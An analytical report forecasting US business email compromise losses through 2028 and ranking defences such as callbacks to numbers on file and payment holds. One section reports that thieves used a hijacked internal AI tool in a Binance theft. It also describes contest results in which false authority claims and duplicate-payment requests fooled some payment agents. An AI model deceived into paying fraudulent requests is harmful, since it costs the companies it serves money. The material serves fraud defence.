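In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of its own AI tools in the process. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises Binance's incident report. In June an engineer on the team that runs the exchange's wallets clicked a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced the engineer's computer, but the thieves had already learned who did what on the team.

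In September the thieves offered another engineer a job at a company that didn't exist. The interviews included a video call with the supposed chief executive, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). The engineer then downloaded a coding test containing malware onto a work computer. On October 20th the thieves used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used one developer's machine and the other's stolen credentials to attack the service that signs wallet transactions.

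The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports that unauthorised transfers continued for nearly four hours. Binance said about $2.85 billion, 45% of the total, had been frozen. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element. The other steps were a fake recruiter, malicious software, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and Segal says "none of it required a model". Segal seems right about AI, but Binance also described the thieves' method of authorising transactions as advanced and had to build new procedures to revoke their access.

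The published accounts don't explain how the thieves used the tool. They may have tricked the model or simply used permissions the tool already had. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, so excessive permissions are a plausible explanation.

The theft is an imperfect guide to invoice fraud because the thieves didn't persuade anyone to pay. They got engineers to run malicious software and then made the transfers themselves, without an invoice, an approver or a receiving bank. Few companies hold billions of dollars that a script can send, and few criminals can spend five months on one target. The amount stolen is also twice the BEC loss reported for 2025, so including it in the BEC record would triple that year's total without adding information about invoice fraud.

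The danger of an AI tool with broad permissions does carry over. A criminal who takes over a clerk's mailbox today can write convincing emails from it. If the clerk can also tell an agent to change a supplier's bank details, the criminal may be able to do the same.

### Would an agent be harder to deceive than a clerk?

The best argument for agents is that they can apply a check every time, even when a request is marked urgent or secret. An agent doesn't get tired or worry about annoying the chief executive. Criminals will still try to exploit rank. More than a third of the attacks in Uchibeke's contest involved a false claim of authority, but most attacks of all kinds failed wherever the rules named the permitted payees.

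An agent can be just as consistent in making a mistake, whereas a clerk might become suspicious by the third request. When sellers asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times.

The best argument against letting agents make payments is that criminals can test attacks on them cheaply and in bulk. About 98% of the attacks in Uchibeke's contest came within one week, even though the prizes were worth much less than a typical invoice. A criminal could buy the same product as the victim and practise on it privately, whereas every failed attempt on a clerk risks alerting the company. The criminal's own agents could also do the practising.

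It is uncertain how far a successful attack would spread. In Uchibeke's test, only 73 of 2,809 attacks worked on any model, and just one worked on five. By contrast, one plain false invoice in *Render Before Reading* (2026) worked on all four models that people had attacked, though on a single test task. Companies that use the same product and model are therefore most exposed to the same attack, and a weakness common to the whole market is less likely.

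### Why the BEC record is a weak base rate

The BEC record measures how often criminals deceive people, and the FBI publishes no separate figures for payments made by agents. Even if it did, a forecaster couldn't turn them into a rate without knowing how many invoices agents handle. Any rate would also go out of date quickly, since two models from the same company can behave in opposite ways. The BEC figures for the amounts at stake and the chance of recovery should apply better to agents, because the invoices and the banks are the same.

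The assumptions used for synthetic voices give a rough range for the success rate. Without a cloned voice, 29 of 1,000 plausible false requests succeed at a company whose staff skip one callback in ten. If an agent referred every new bank account for a callback, about 10 would succeed, a third as many. An agent that accepts the explanation in the message resembles a payer who relies on inbound confirmation, so 200 would succeed, about seven times as many. The published tests don't show which kind of agent companies will mostly use, so the central estimate is that agents leave the success rate unchanged.

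The effect on the national total depends on the share of false requests that agents decide without a person. If that share is 2% in 2028, and the companies involved otherwise resemble the one above, the number of false requests that are paid would change by between −1% and +12%. At 10%, the range would be −7% to +59%. Both shares are guesses, and neither range covers a year in which one weakness affects many companies at once, which a forecaster should treat as a separate, unlikely case.

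## A worked forecast of losses through 2028

This forecast covers the BEC losses that the FBI will report for 2026, 2027 and 2028. It starts with recent growth and the size of past errors, then adds an effect for criminals' use of AI. The AI effect excludes payer agents because the estimates for them were too uncertain to move the central figure in either direction.

### The trend

Reported losses rose 11.1% in three years, from $2.742 billion in 2022 to $3.047 billion in 2025, or 3.6% a year compounded. At the same rate, losses would reach $3.16 billion in 2026, $3.27 billion in 2027 and $3.39 billion in 2028. Consumer prices rose almost as fast after 2022, so this forecast implies that losses will barely grow after inflation.

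The result depends heavily on the year in which the trend starts. The earliest loss below comes from the FBI's *2018 Internet Crime Report*.

| Trend starts in | Growth a year | Loss in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 13.0% | $4.39 billion |
| 2021 | 6.2% | $3.65 billion |
| 2022 | 3.6% | $3.39 billion |
| 2023 | 1.7% | $3.20 billion |

The best starting point for the trend is 2022. ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year, so growth since then covers the period in which criminals have had chatbots and leaves out the years when BEC was still spreading quickly. The trend already includes whatever criminals had gained from AI by 2025, so adding those gains separately would count them twice.

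### How wrong a trend can be

Since 2018 the yearly change in reported losses has ranged from a fall of 6% to a rise of 37%. The standard deviation, which measures how far the changes typically lie from their average, is about 13% for all seven changes and 8% for the last three. Both figures use logarithms, so that a rise and the fall that cancels it count as the same size. The seven changes include two large jumps from the period of fast growth, and three changes are too few to rely on, so a standard deviation of 10% is a reasonable compromise.

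Errors accumulate in two ways. Each year brings a new swing, and the growth rate may itself be wrong, because it comes from only three changes. If the swings are independent of each other, the spread after n years is

spread = 10% × √(n + n²/3)

The n term inside the root represents the yearly swings, and the n²/3 term represents the error in the growth rate, which repeats every year. The spread is 11.5% after one year, 18% after two and 24.5% after three. A range that should contain the true figure 80% of the time extends 1.28 spreads on either side of the trend.

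| Year | Trend | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $3.16 billion | $2.7–3.7 billion |
| 2027 | $3.27 billion | $2.6–4.1 billion |
| 2028 | $3.39 billion | $2.5–4.6 billion |

The same method, projecting the previous three years' growth one year ahead, would have given forecasts 7% too high for 2022, 8% too high for 2023, 24% too high for 2024 and 5% too low for 2025. The typical error, about 12%, is close to the 11.5% that the formula gives.

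The method did worse when forecasting three years ahead. At the end of 2022, it would have projected $4.23 billion for 2025, which is 39% more than the FBI reported. The low end of its 80% range would have been $3.09 billion, just above the actual $3.05 billion. Ranges this wide are therefore reasonable, given how badly a sensible method performed the last time growth changed.

### Adding AI

The formula for AI's effect splits the trend into two parts:

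loss = trend × [(1 − f) + f × v × s × m]

Here f is the share of attacks that criminals convert to AI after 2025, weighted by the money those attacks would bring in without it. For converted attacks, v multiplies the number of attempts, s the success rate and m the amount of each payment, all relative to the same attacks done without AI. The first term, 1 − f, is the share of losses from attacks that criminals don't convert.

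Suppose criminals convert 30% of attacks to AI agents and cloned voices (f = 0.3), and that with these tools they make 1.5 times as many attempts (v = 1.5), succeed 1.2 times as often (s = 1.2) and steal the usual amount (m = 1).

1. The converted attacks bring in 1.5 × 1.2 × 1 = 1.8 times as much as before.
2. Of the $3.39 billion trend for 2028, 70% is unaffected, which is $2.37 billion.
3. The other 30%, or $1.02 billion, grows 1.8 times to $1.83 billion.
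4. The total is $4.20 billion, or 1.24 times the trend.

The increase over the trend equals f × (v × s × m − 1), which here is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. If v × s × m is 1, AI does not change total losses, no matter how many criminals adopt it. We can therefore infer little about losses from evidence that most fraudsters use AI, unless we also have evidence about v, s and m.

### Three scenarios

Each input below is a judgement. The evidence limits the choices but does not determine them.

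| | Weak effect | Moderate effect | Strong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share converted by 2028 (f) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Attempts (v) | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Success rate (s) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Amount (m) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| v × s × m | 0.81 | 1.44 | 2.7 |
| Multiple of the trend | 0.94 | 1.18 | 2.02 |
| Loss in 2028 | $3.19 billion | $3.98 billion | $6.84 billion |
| Probability | 35% | 50% | 15% |

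In the weak scenario, criminals send more messages to companies that are less likely to pay, and mail filters improve. Microsoft's finding that volumes were back to normal by mid-2026 is the main reason to expect only a modest rise in attempts. The mean loss per complaint falls by a tenth, as it did between 2023 and 2025. Losses end up slightly below the trend. This can happen even though rings choose to use AI, because it saves each ring labour even if it brings in less money per attack, and filters that improve in response to one ring's messages also stop those of others.

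The moderate scenario uses the central estimate that attempts double. The matching estimate for the success rate, which excludes faked voices, was 0.7. Cloned voices could add about 10% to the number of paid requests, which raises 0.7 to roughly 0.8. The share converted is the least certain number. Gressel and colleagues found that fully automated conversations were still uncommon in scam compounds, but the share converted could plausibly reach 40% of BEC takings after three more years.

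A rough check is to apply the same changes to the whole 2025 loss, without any trend or converted share. This gives 2 × 0.7 × 1.1 × 0.9 = 1.39 times $3.05 billion, or $4.2 billion. The two methods share most of their assumptions, so their agreement is not strong evidence, but it shows that the result doesn't depend much on the guess about f.

In the strong scenario, rings use agents to study fewer companies closely and cloned voices to reassure the payers. Attempts rise by only half, but the success rate reaches the top of its estimated range. Amounts rise by a fifth to allow for the larger sums that a fake chief executive can request on a call.

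The weak scenario gets a high probability because BEC losses rose only 11% over three years when cheap writing tools were available. The strong scenario would require losses to grow at a rate not recorded since 2021.

### The limit set by receiving accounts

The formula assumes that criminals can collect every payment they persuade somebody to make. They need receiving accounts for that, so the forecast should be the smaller of the formula's result and the amount those accounts can handle.

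Nobody counts the accounts that fraud rings use, but past growth in losses gives an idea of how quickly rings can add them. BEC losses rose 1.85-fold between 2018 and 2021, mostly through ordinary bank transfers. The 2.5-fold ceiling based on investment fraud is probably too high for rings that depend on banks, so a doubling in three years is a reasonable limit for BEC. This limits BEC losses to $3.8 billion in 2026, $4.8 billion in 2027 and $6.1 billion in 2028, which lowers the strong scenario's 2028 forecast from $6.8 billion to $6.1 billion. The other two scenarios stay well below the limit.

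Losses could exceed this limit because a ring with few accounts can save them for its largest invoices, so the number of payments should stop growing before the dollar total does. If BEC thieves learned to bypass banks as investment fraudsters do, the limit would be 2.5-fold, or $7.6 billion, and the strong scenario would return to $6.8 billion.

### The combined forecast

Criminals will not convert their methods all at once, so the table assumes that a third of the conversion in each scenario has happened by 2026 and two thirds by 2027. The last two columns combine the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, and add the spread from past errors around each one. Losses are as likely to be above the median as below it.

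| Year | Weak | Moderate | Strong, with account limit | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $3.10 billion | $3.34 billion | $3.84 billion | $3.3 billion | $2.8–4.0 billion |
| 2027 | $3.15 billion | $3.65 billion | $4.84 billion | $3.6 billion | $2.7–4.9 billion |
| 2028 | $3.19 billion | $3.98 billion | $6.09 billion | $3.9 billion | $2.6–6.1 billion |

The forecast gives a 45% chance that reported losses in 2028 exceed $4 billion, a 10% chance that they are at least double the 2025 level, and a 22% chance that they are below it. The range extends further above the median than below it because of the strong scenario.

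The forecast leaves out one unlikely event, in which criminals exploit a weakness in a widely used payer agent at many companies in the same year. The chance of a doubling is therefore slightly higher than 10%, but there is no record from which to estimate the difference.

### Which input matters most

A forecaster can find out which guess matters most by changing one input of the moderate scenario at a time and keeping the others fixed. The ranges for attempts and success rate come from the earlier estimates for AI agents. The results leave out the account limit.

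| Input changed | Values tried | Loss in 2028 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share converted | 0.2 to 0.6 | $3.7–4.3 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Amount | 0.8 to 1.2 | $3.8–4.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Success rate | 0.4 to 1.5 | $3.0–5.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Attempts, success rate fixed | 1.2 to 5 | $3.2–6.9 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Attempts, success rate adjusted | 1.2 to 5 | $3.5–4.5 billion | $1.0 billion |

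The success rate becomes the most important input when it varies with the number of attempts. The fifth row pairs five times the attempts with a success rate of 0.4, and 1.2 times the attempts with a rate of 1, which shrinks the range to $1 billion. Attempts seem to matter most only when the success rate doesn't change with them.

A forecaster with limited time should therefore look for evidence on how often payers accept a false request, even though counts of fraudulent emails are much easier to find. The share of attacks converted matters little in the moderate scenario, where each extra tenth adds $0.15 billion. It matters more in the strong scenario, where converted attacks are very profitable and an extra tenth would add almost $0.6 billion before the account limit.

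### If the published loss leaves out recovered money

The forecast has no term for recovery because reported loss most likely counts all the money victims sent, including any they later got back. This reading fits the FBI's notes for 2021, in which an analyst changes the loss amount if the complaint data does not support it. That describes correcting an error rather than subtracting a refund.

A forecaster who wants victims' final losses should multiply the forecast by 1 minus the recovery rate as a separate last step. At a recovery rate of 15%, the moderate scenario's $3.98 billion becomes $3.39 billion. If instant payments lower the rate to 12%, it becomes $3.51 billion, which is 3.5% higher. If the FBI's published figure already subtracts recovered money, the same drop in the recovery rate would raise that figure by the same percentage. This is much smaller than an ordinary year's change,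 so being wrong about the FBI's definition would not seriously harm the forecast.

Changes in recovery should not also go into m. When a thief moves money faster, less of it can be frozen, but the amount stolen does not increase, so including recovery in m would count the change twice and inflate the result.

### Deloitte's $40 billion

The best-known outside forecast is from the consultancy Deloitte, which advises companies on fraud. It predicted in May 2024 that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023.

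The $40 billion forecast must cover fraud of every kind, with or without AI, though people often take it to be the amount that criminals will steal using AI. It starts from $12.3 billion in 2023, and AI-enabled fraud can't have made up nearly all of the $12.5 billion in losses reported to the FBI that year. Deloitte (2024) later wrote more clearly that AI could drive an increase from some $12 billion to $40 billion. On that wording, AI could account for at most the increase of about $28 billion. Quartz described the same figures as American banking losses, but much of the money in the FBI's total comes from people who bought cryptocurrency for fake investments, and banks don't usually bear those losses.

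Deloitte scored each of the 26 crime types that the FBI tracks for exposure to generative AI. It then used past trends and the opinions of its own fraud specialists to assign each type a growth rate under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. The published description does not include the scores or growth rates, so outsiders can't check them or tell whether Deloitte expected more victims or larger thefts. The headline numbers also don't quite match, because Deloitte's stated growth rate of 32% a year would lead to $37 billion, while reaching $40 billion would take 34%.

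The total has nevertheless fitted well so far.

| Year | Steady path to $40 billion | All losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | $16.5 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $22.2 billion | $20.9 billion |
| 2026 | $29.8 billion | not yet published |
| 2027 | $40.0 billion | not yet published |

Losses would now have to grow by 38% a year to reach $40 billion in 2027. They grew by 26% in 2025, and two more years at that pace would bring them to about $33 billion.

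The good fit of Deloitte's forecast is weak evidence about AI, because a forecast that ignored AI could have fit as well. Total losses grew about 44% a year from 2020 to 2023, so Deloitte was projecting slower growth. Investment fraud accounted for about half of the increase after 2023, and BEC for about 1%. Complaints that mention AI accounted for $893 million in 2025, or 4% of all losses. That figure is a minimum, but it is far from enough to show that AI caused the growth.

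For BEC alone, Deloitte's figures fit much worse. It estimated that email fraud losses from generative AI "could total about US$11.5 billion by 2027" if criminals adopted the technology aggressively. If that is the loss for 2027 alone, losses would have to grow about 41% a year from 2023. At that rate, they would have reached $5.8 billion in 2025, nearly twice the actual figure. Under the AI formula, the remaining growth would require each attack to bring in 3.5 times as much as before, even if criminals converted every attack to AI. If they converted 60%, each converted attack would have to bring in 5.2 times as much.

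The word "total" might instead mean several years added together. BEC losses for 2024 to 2027 add up to $12.2 billion on the trend alone, so on that reading the estimate would roughly match all BEC losses and would require criminals to use AI in nearly every case. An aggressive scenario can be unlikely, and Deloitte did not present it as its main forecast, but the estimate can't be scored when its two readings give such different results.

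### Other outside forecasts

In 2025 Deloitte published another forecast, for fraud in which victims authorise the payments themselves. It expects American losses to rise from an estimated $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or to $18.2 billion if AI-driven fraud outpaces defences. These figures imply growth of 16% or 22% a year, compared with 32% in the earlier forecast. The two forecasts are too different to show that Deloitte changed its view, because the later one uses 20 fraud categories from the Federal Trade Commission's consumer complaints instead of the FBI's figures.

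Differing definitions also make the forecast hard to check. Deloitte estimated that impostor scams cost Americans about $2.5 billion in authorised payments in 2024. The FTC (2026) says people reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, but that figure covers every payment method, so the difference between the two is not one year's growth.

The forecast is of limited use for BEC because it covers consumers and most of the growth it predicts comes from investment scams. If BEC losses did grow by 16% a year, they would reach about $4.7 billion in 2028, between the moderate and strong scenarios, so the forecast is consistent with the range given here.

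A forecast of BEC losses can appear several billion dollars too low or too high if the forecaster hasn't chosen the measure in advance. According to Trend Micro's *FBI Report*, the security company's prediction for 2018 fell more than $3 billion short of the FBI's figure of $12.5 billion. But that figure was a running total of exposed loss since 2013, while victims' reported loss for 2018 was $1.3 billion.

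The same problem affects wider estimates of fraud. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives a record $15.9 billion in reported scam losses alongside estimates of more than $500 billion a year. A forecaster could choose between those figures afterward and declare almost any forecast correct.

### Keeping score

A forecast is easiest to check if the forecaster writes it as yes-or-no questions and records a probability for each. A good question names the source, the measure and a deadline. For example, "Will the BEC loss for 2026 in the FBI's annual report exceed $3.3 billion?" names the source and the measure, and the forecaster can base the deadline on when the FBI published past reports.

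WaterISAC's *FBI's IC3 Releases 2023 Internet Crime Report* (2024) shows that the 2023 report was out by March 7th, 2024. According to Nacha, the FBI released the next one on April 23rd, 2025, so a deadline of June 30th leaves room for a delay. The question should also refer to the table of exact losses, because an FBI brochure rounds the 2025 figure to $3 billion, which could change the answer if the loss is close to the threshold.

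| Question | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will the BEC loss reported for 2026 exceed $3.3 billion? | June 30th, 2027 | 50% |
| Will it be below $2.8 billion? | June 30th, 2027 | 10% |
| Will the FBI receive more than 27,000 BEC complaints for 2026? | June 30th, 2027 | 45% |
| Will at least 270 of them mention AI, twice the number for 2025? | June 30th, 2027 | 60% |
| Will the BEC loss reported for 2027 exceed $4 billion? | June 30th, 2028 | 30% |
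| Will the BEC loss reported for 2028 be at least double that for 2025? | June 30th, 2029 | 10% |

The loss probabilities come from the combined forecast. The probability for complaints comes from a base rate. Complaints would have to rise by 9%, and they rose by at least that much in three of the past seven years. The fourth probability is mostly a guess, because the FBI has counted mentions of AI for only one year. Publicity about cloned voices should increase those mentions.

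The Brier score grades each answer by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, a wrong forecast made with certainty scores 1, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Here are three forecasters' scores on the first question. The second trusts the trend alone, which gives a 35% chance, and the third is sure that AI will cause a surge.

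| Forecaster | Probability | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Trend only | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Expects a surge | 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Under this rule, forecasters expect the best score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects an average score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse 0.30 by claiming to be certain. One question shows little about a forecaster's skill, because someone who expects a surge could be right by luck. The average over many questions is a better guide. The six questions above are related, since a large rise in losses would settle several of them the same way, so they provide less information than six independent questions would.

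The 80% ranges should be checked separately. About eight in ten results should fall within them. If nearly all do, the ranges are too wide, and if only half do, they are too narrow.

### When to change the estimate

The most important new evidence will be the FBI's report for 2026, due in the spring of 2027. Forecasters should then update the probability of each scenario according to how well it predicted the reported losses.

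Suppose the FBI reports $3.8 billion, almost exactly the strong scenario's forecast. Given the one-year spread of 11.5%, this result is about 0.54 times as likely under the moderate scenario as under the strong one, and 0.21 times as likely under the weak one. Multiplying by the original probabilities gives 0.15 for the strong scenario, 0.27 for the moderate and 0.07 for the weak. Dividing each by their sum gives updated probabilities of 30%, 55% and 15%. The strong scenario is now twice as likely as before, but still less likely than the moderate one, because a single high year is often just year-to-year variation.

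| Loss reported for 2026 | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Average of the scenarios for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 35% | 50% | 15% | $4.0 billion |
| $2.8 billion | 60% | 39% | 1% | $3.5 billion |
| $3.3 billion | 35% | 58% | 7% | $3.9 billion |
| $3.8 billion | 15% | 55% | 30% | $4.5 billion |

Other signs may appear earlier or concern only one input. The changes below apply to the moderate scenario's forecast of $3.98 billion for 2028, and their sizes are based on judgement.

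| Sign | What to change | Effect on the 2028 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft counts 50% more BEC emails than a year earlier, two quarters in a row | Attempts from 2 to 3, success rate from 0.8 to 0.6 | +$0.2 billion |
| Several payers ring a number already on file and a cloned voice answers | Success rate from 0.8 to 1 | +$0.5 billion |
| The mean loss per complaint passes $140,000 | Amount from 0.9 to 1.1 | +$0.4 billion |
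| Cryptocurrency reaches 10% of BEC losses, up from 2.7% in 2025 | Account limit from $6.1 billion to $7.6 billion | None; strong scenario rises to $6.8 billion |
| Most American banks introduce a payee-name check | Whole forecast down by up to an eighth | Up to −$0.5 billion |
| Complaints that mention AI double | Nothing | None |

The second sign changes the forecast a lot because it would contradict the evidence that callbacks still work. The reduction for payee-name checks matches the recent yearly fall in British redirection fraud, and it is an upper bound because the checks may not have caused that fall. Mentions of AI alone do not change the forecast, since they depend on what victims notice.

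One large theft should not change the forecast either, unless it reveals a method that other criminals could copy. A $50 million loss would add about 1.5% to a year's total, which the ranges already allow for. If the theft does reveal such a method, the forecaster should change the input that the method affects.

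## Choosing defences that the forecast supports

The weak and strong scenarios for 2028 differ by almost $3 billion, but a company can choose most of its defences without knowing which will come true. It should check whether each one relies on somebody noticing that a message, voice or face is fake. Those that do get worse as the fakes get better, so they fail most often in the strong scenario, when losses are highest. Ringing a supplier on a number already on file, by contrast, works about as well against a perfect imitation as against a clumsy one.

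*From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026), from the treasurers' association AFP, calls "procedure, not perception" the best defence. Only 6% of the treasury staff AFP surveyed had confirmed a deepfake incident, while 40% didn't know whether they had experienced one. People who can't tell afterwards whether a caller was fake probably won't notice during the call.

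### A ranking for every scenario

The order below is a judgement. It weighs how well each defence copes with better fakes against how much money it can save.

| Rank | Defence | Must somebody spot a fake? | In the strong scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Callback to a number already on file | No | Almost as effective, if staff make every call |
| 2 | Few people able to edit supplier records | No | Unchanged |
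| 3 | Payment caps and lists of approved payees | No | Unchanged, but they limit a loss without detecting it |
| 4 | Payee-name check | No | Weaker if rings open more accounts in matching names |
| 5 | Login protection | No | Unchanged, but requests from outside still arrive |
| 6 | Payment hold | No, if somebody contacts the supplier during it | Slightly longer holds become worthwhile |
| 7 | Fast recall and a complaint to the FBI | No | Weaker if thieves move money faster |
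| 8 | Second approver who sees the same documents | Yes | Much weaker |
| 9 | Email filters | Yes | Uncertain, because filters also improve |
| 10 | Staff training and deepfake detectors | Yes | Much weaker |

Control over supplier records comes second because a callback works only if the phone number in the record is correct. Recall ranks low because most stolen money never comes back. Nacha's *Staying Safe with ACH* (2025) describes a reversal as an attempt to reclaim money that may not succeed. But preparing for a recall costs almost nothing, so every company should know whom to ring at its bank.

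The last three defences are still useful if they are cheap. In the weak scenario, criminals send many more poor messages, and filters and alert staff stop most of them. But a company shouldn't change a bank account just because a filter passed the email and the voice sounded right.

Treasury staff rank the main controls in much the same way. AFP (2026) surveyed 465 of them, and 63% rated callbacks very effective, compared with 42% for staff training. These are opinions, mostly from people at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Since 94% said their organisations already make callbacks, such companies have more to gain from making the call every time than from writing a new policy.

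Video calls are harder to classify. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Best Practices for ACH Electronic Payments* (2022) allowed a video call instead of a phone call if staff would recognise the payee. A former treasurer told AFP that his company made new suppliers confirm their bank details on a recorded video call. The recording may help investigators later, but both checks now depend on staff spotting a synthetic face, unless the payer sends the invitation to contact details it already held.

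### A callback procedure, step by step

The procedure below combines advice from banks and public auditors with some additions that follow from the ways callbacks fail.

1. **What triggers it.** Staff make the call for any request to change a supplier's bank details, phone number, email address or contact person, and for a new supplier's first bank details. The rule also covers changes that arrive through the company's own supplier website. If an executive seems to ask for an unusual payment, staff ring the executive. Until the call succeeds, the company keeps paying the old account. If the supplier really has closed it, the payment will normally bounce, which is a nuisance but not a loss.

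2. **Where the number comes from.** The caller takes it from a document older than the request, such as the signed contract or an invoice the company has already paid. Numbers in the email, the new invoice or any attachment don't count. For a new supplier, staff can look up the main switchboard in an official register.

3. **Who calls.** The caller is an employee who did not receive the request and cannot edit supplier records. JPMorgan Chase's *Defending against business email compromise* warns against asking the supplier to ring instead, because a criminal who reads the supplier's email will know when to call. If the supplier does ring, the employee hangs up and dials the number on file.

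4. **What the caller asks.** The caller asks for the person responsible for the change, not whoever picks up. JPMorgan Chase gives the example of an accounts employee who checks with the finance chief by email and gets an answer from the criminal who controls that mailbox. The caller then asks whether the person requested a change and has them read out the new account number. Reading it to them and waiting for a "yes" is a weaker test. A passphrase agreed in advance adds a further check, provided nobody has ever emailed it.

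5. **What the caller records.** The form shows the number dialled, the document it came from, the name of the person reached, the date and time, and the answer. A manager compares the form with the old document before anyone enters the change.

6. **What happens when nobody answers.** Nothing changes. The caller tries again the next working day and then tries another number on file. A manager may delay the payment further but may not waive the call, because a criminal would ask for exactly that exception.

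7. **How the company protects its phone records.** Only one or two people can edit them. A new phone number takes effect after a callback to the old one, and the system keeps the old number and the date of the change. If new bank details arrive within a few months of a new phone number, the caller uses the older number. The Washington auditors warn that changing the contact details can be a criminal's first step towards changing the account.

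A fraud against Baltimore shows why the fourth step needs a list of names. The city sent $376,213 to a thief after staff accepted a call purportedly from a chief financial officer. CBS News reports that the payments bureau had no list of the people authorised to sign for each supplier and did not verify the change independently. The account held $38,730 when the bank froze it.

A small company may not have enough staff to separate all these jobs. In that case, the owner can approve the changes, or an outside accountant can make the calls. It is most important that the person who received the request does not also make the call.

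### How an auditor can see that staff skip the call

Deloitte's *Case 22-7c EGF Apparel* (2025), a teaching case about an invented retailer, describes a callback policy that went largely unenforced. Staff were supposed to find an old paid invoice, ring the supplier on the number printed there and attach the evidence to a form. Over eleven months the company processed about 110 changes of bank details, but only five forms contained the evidence. The assistant controller had approved all the changes after checking that each form included an account number. The company discovered that it had lost $3 million when the real supplier asked about its unpaid invoices, more than five weeks after the fraudulent change.

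An auditor who counted signatures at that company would have found perfect compliance. It is better to start from the payment system's own log of changes, which also includes any that have no form, and compare each one with the form and the phone system's record of outgoing calls. The signs of skipping are

- no outgoing call to the supplier before the change;
- a call that staff made after the new details were already in the system;
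- a call to a number that appears only in the request;
- a call of a few seconds, or many forms that somebody filled in at the same time.

Treasury staff in AFP's survey described two cases in which the check on a new account failed. In one, accounts staff called the number in the email, so an auditor who asked only whether they had called would have found no problem. In the other, someone entered the new account before the treasury department could confirm it.

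If staff skip one call in ten at random, an auditor who checks 30 changes has a 96% chance of finding at least one. A sample is much less likely to catch staff who skip the call only under pressure. The company can test for this by sending its accounts department a few false requests each year, some urgent or apparently from the chief executive, and counting how many lead to a call. Ten tests a year give only a rough estimate, but they measure what staff do when someone tries to deceive them.

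The records may also affect insurance. TMLIRP, a risk pool for Texas local governments, warns members that skipping the phone check could affect their coverage.

### What callbacks cost one company

Every input below is invented except the loss per false change, which is the FBI's mean for 2025.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Changes of bank details a year | 400 |
| Share that are fraudulent | 0.5% |
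| Share of those that pass the company's other checks | 20% |
| Loss per false change | $123,000 |
| Time per callback | 15 minutes |
| Cost of staff time | $60 an hour |

Of the 400 change requests the company receives each year, 0.5%, or 2, are false, and it accepts 20% of those, or 0.4. Its expected annual loss is 0.4 × $123,000 = $49,200. Calling about all 400 changes takes 100 hours and costs $6,000. Callbacks therefore save more than they cost if they prevent more than $6,000 ÷ $49,200, or about 12%, of the loss.

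Callbacks should stop far more false requests. Under the assumptions used earlier for synthetic voices, a company that skips one callback in ten pays about 85% fewer false requests than one that trusts incoming calls. At that rate, callbacks would save about $41,800 a year, or $35,800 after the cost of the calls. Making every call would raise the share stopped to about 95% and save another $4,900 a year, enough to pay a manager for 12 minutes of checking per change.

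The scenarios barely affect the decision. The table assumes that the company's expected loss grows in line with the national total.

| Case | Expected loss without callbacks | Share that callbacks must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $49,200 | 12% |
| 2028, weak effect | $51,500 | 12% |
| 2028, moderate effect | $64,300 | 9% |
| 2028, strong effect with account limit | $98,300 | 6% |

The company's own numbers matter more. If it received only one false request every three and a half years, callbacks that stop 85% of the loss would just break even. Each call costs $15 and guards against a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying a thief, so it is worthwhile only if a false change would cost the company more than about $17,600. Changes for small suppliers can reach that sum, because a false account receives every payment until the real supplier complains, which can mean several weeks of invoices. A company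 that exempts suppliers below some limit should keep the limit secret.

The invented 20% is plausible. AFP says that 20 of every 100 attempts at payments fraud succeed, but its figure covers all kinds of fraud, including forged cheques.

### How long to hold a payment

A payment hold helps only if somebody discovers the fraud while the money is still in the company's account. Each extra day is worth its cost as long as

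p × d × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹ > c

where p is the chance that the payment is fraudulent, d is the chance of discovering the fraud on any given day if nobody has yet, n is the number of the day, and c is the cost of one day's delay as a share of the payment. The left side shrinks each day because it becomes more likely that somebody has already discovered the fraud.

In this invented example, a company owes $100,000 to a supplier that has apparently changed banks, and nobody has answered the callback. From the warning signs, staff put the chance of fraud at 1%, so the expected loss from paying now is $1,000. They think they have a 25% chance each day of reaching the real supplier. Each day of delay costs 0.05% of the payment, or $50, in late fees and annoyance.

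| Day | Expected loss avoided | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250 | $50 |
| 2 | $188 | $50 |
| 3 | $141 | $50 |
| 4 | $105 | $50 |
| 5 | $79 | $50 |
| 6 | $59 | $50 |
| 7 | $44 | $50 |

The company should hold the payment for six days, which avoids $822 of expected loss and costs $300. After that it should refuse the new account and leave the supplier to prove its identity. If better fakes doubled the chance of fraud to 2%, the best hold would be only three days longer.

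The amount of a payment doesn't affect how long the company should hold it, because both sides of the comparison grow with the amount. But if each hold takes half an hour of staff time, costing $30, the company gains only from holding payments above about $5,700 and should ask for other proof for smaller ones.

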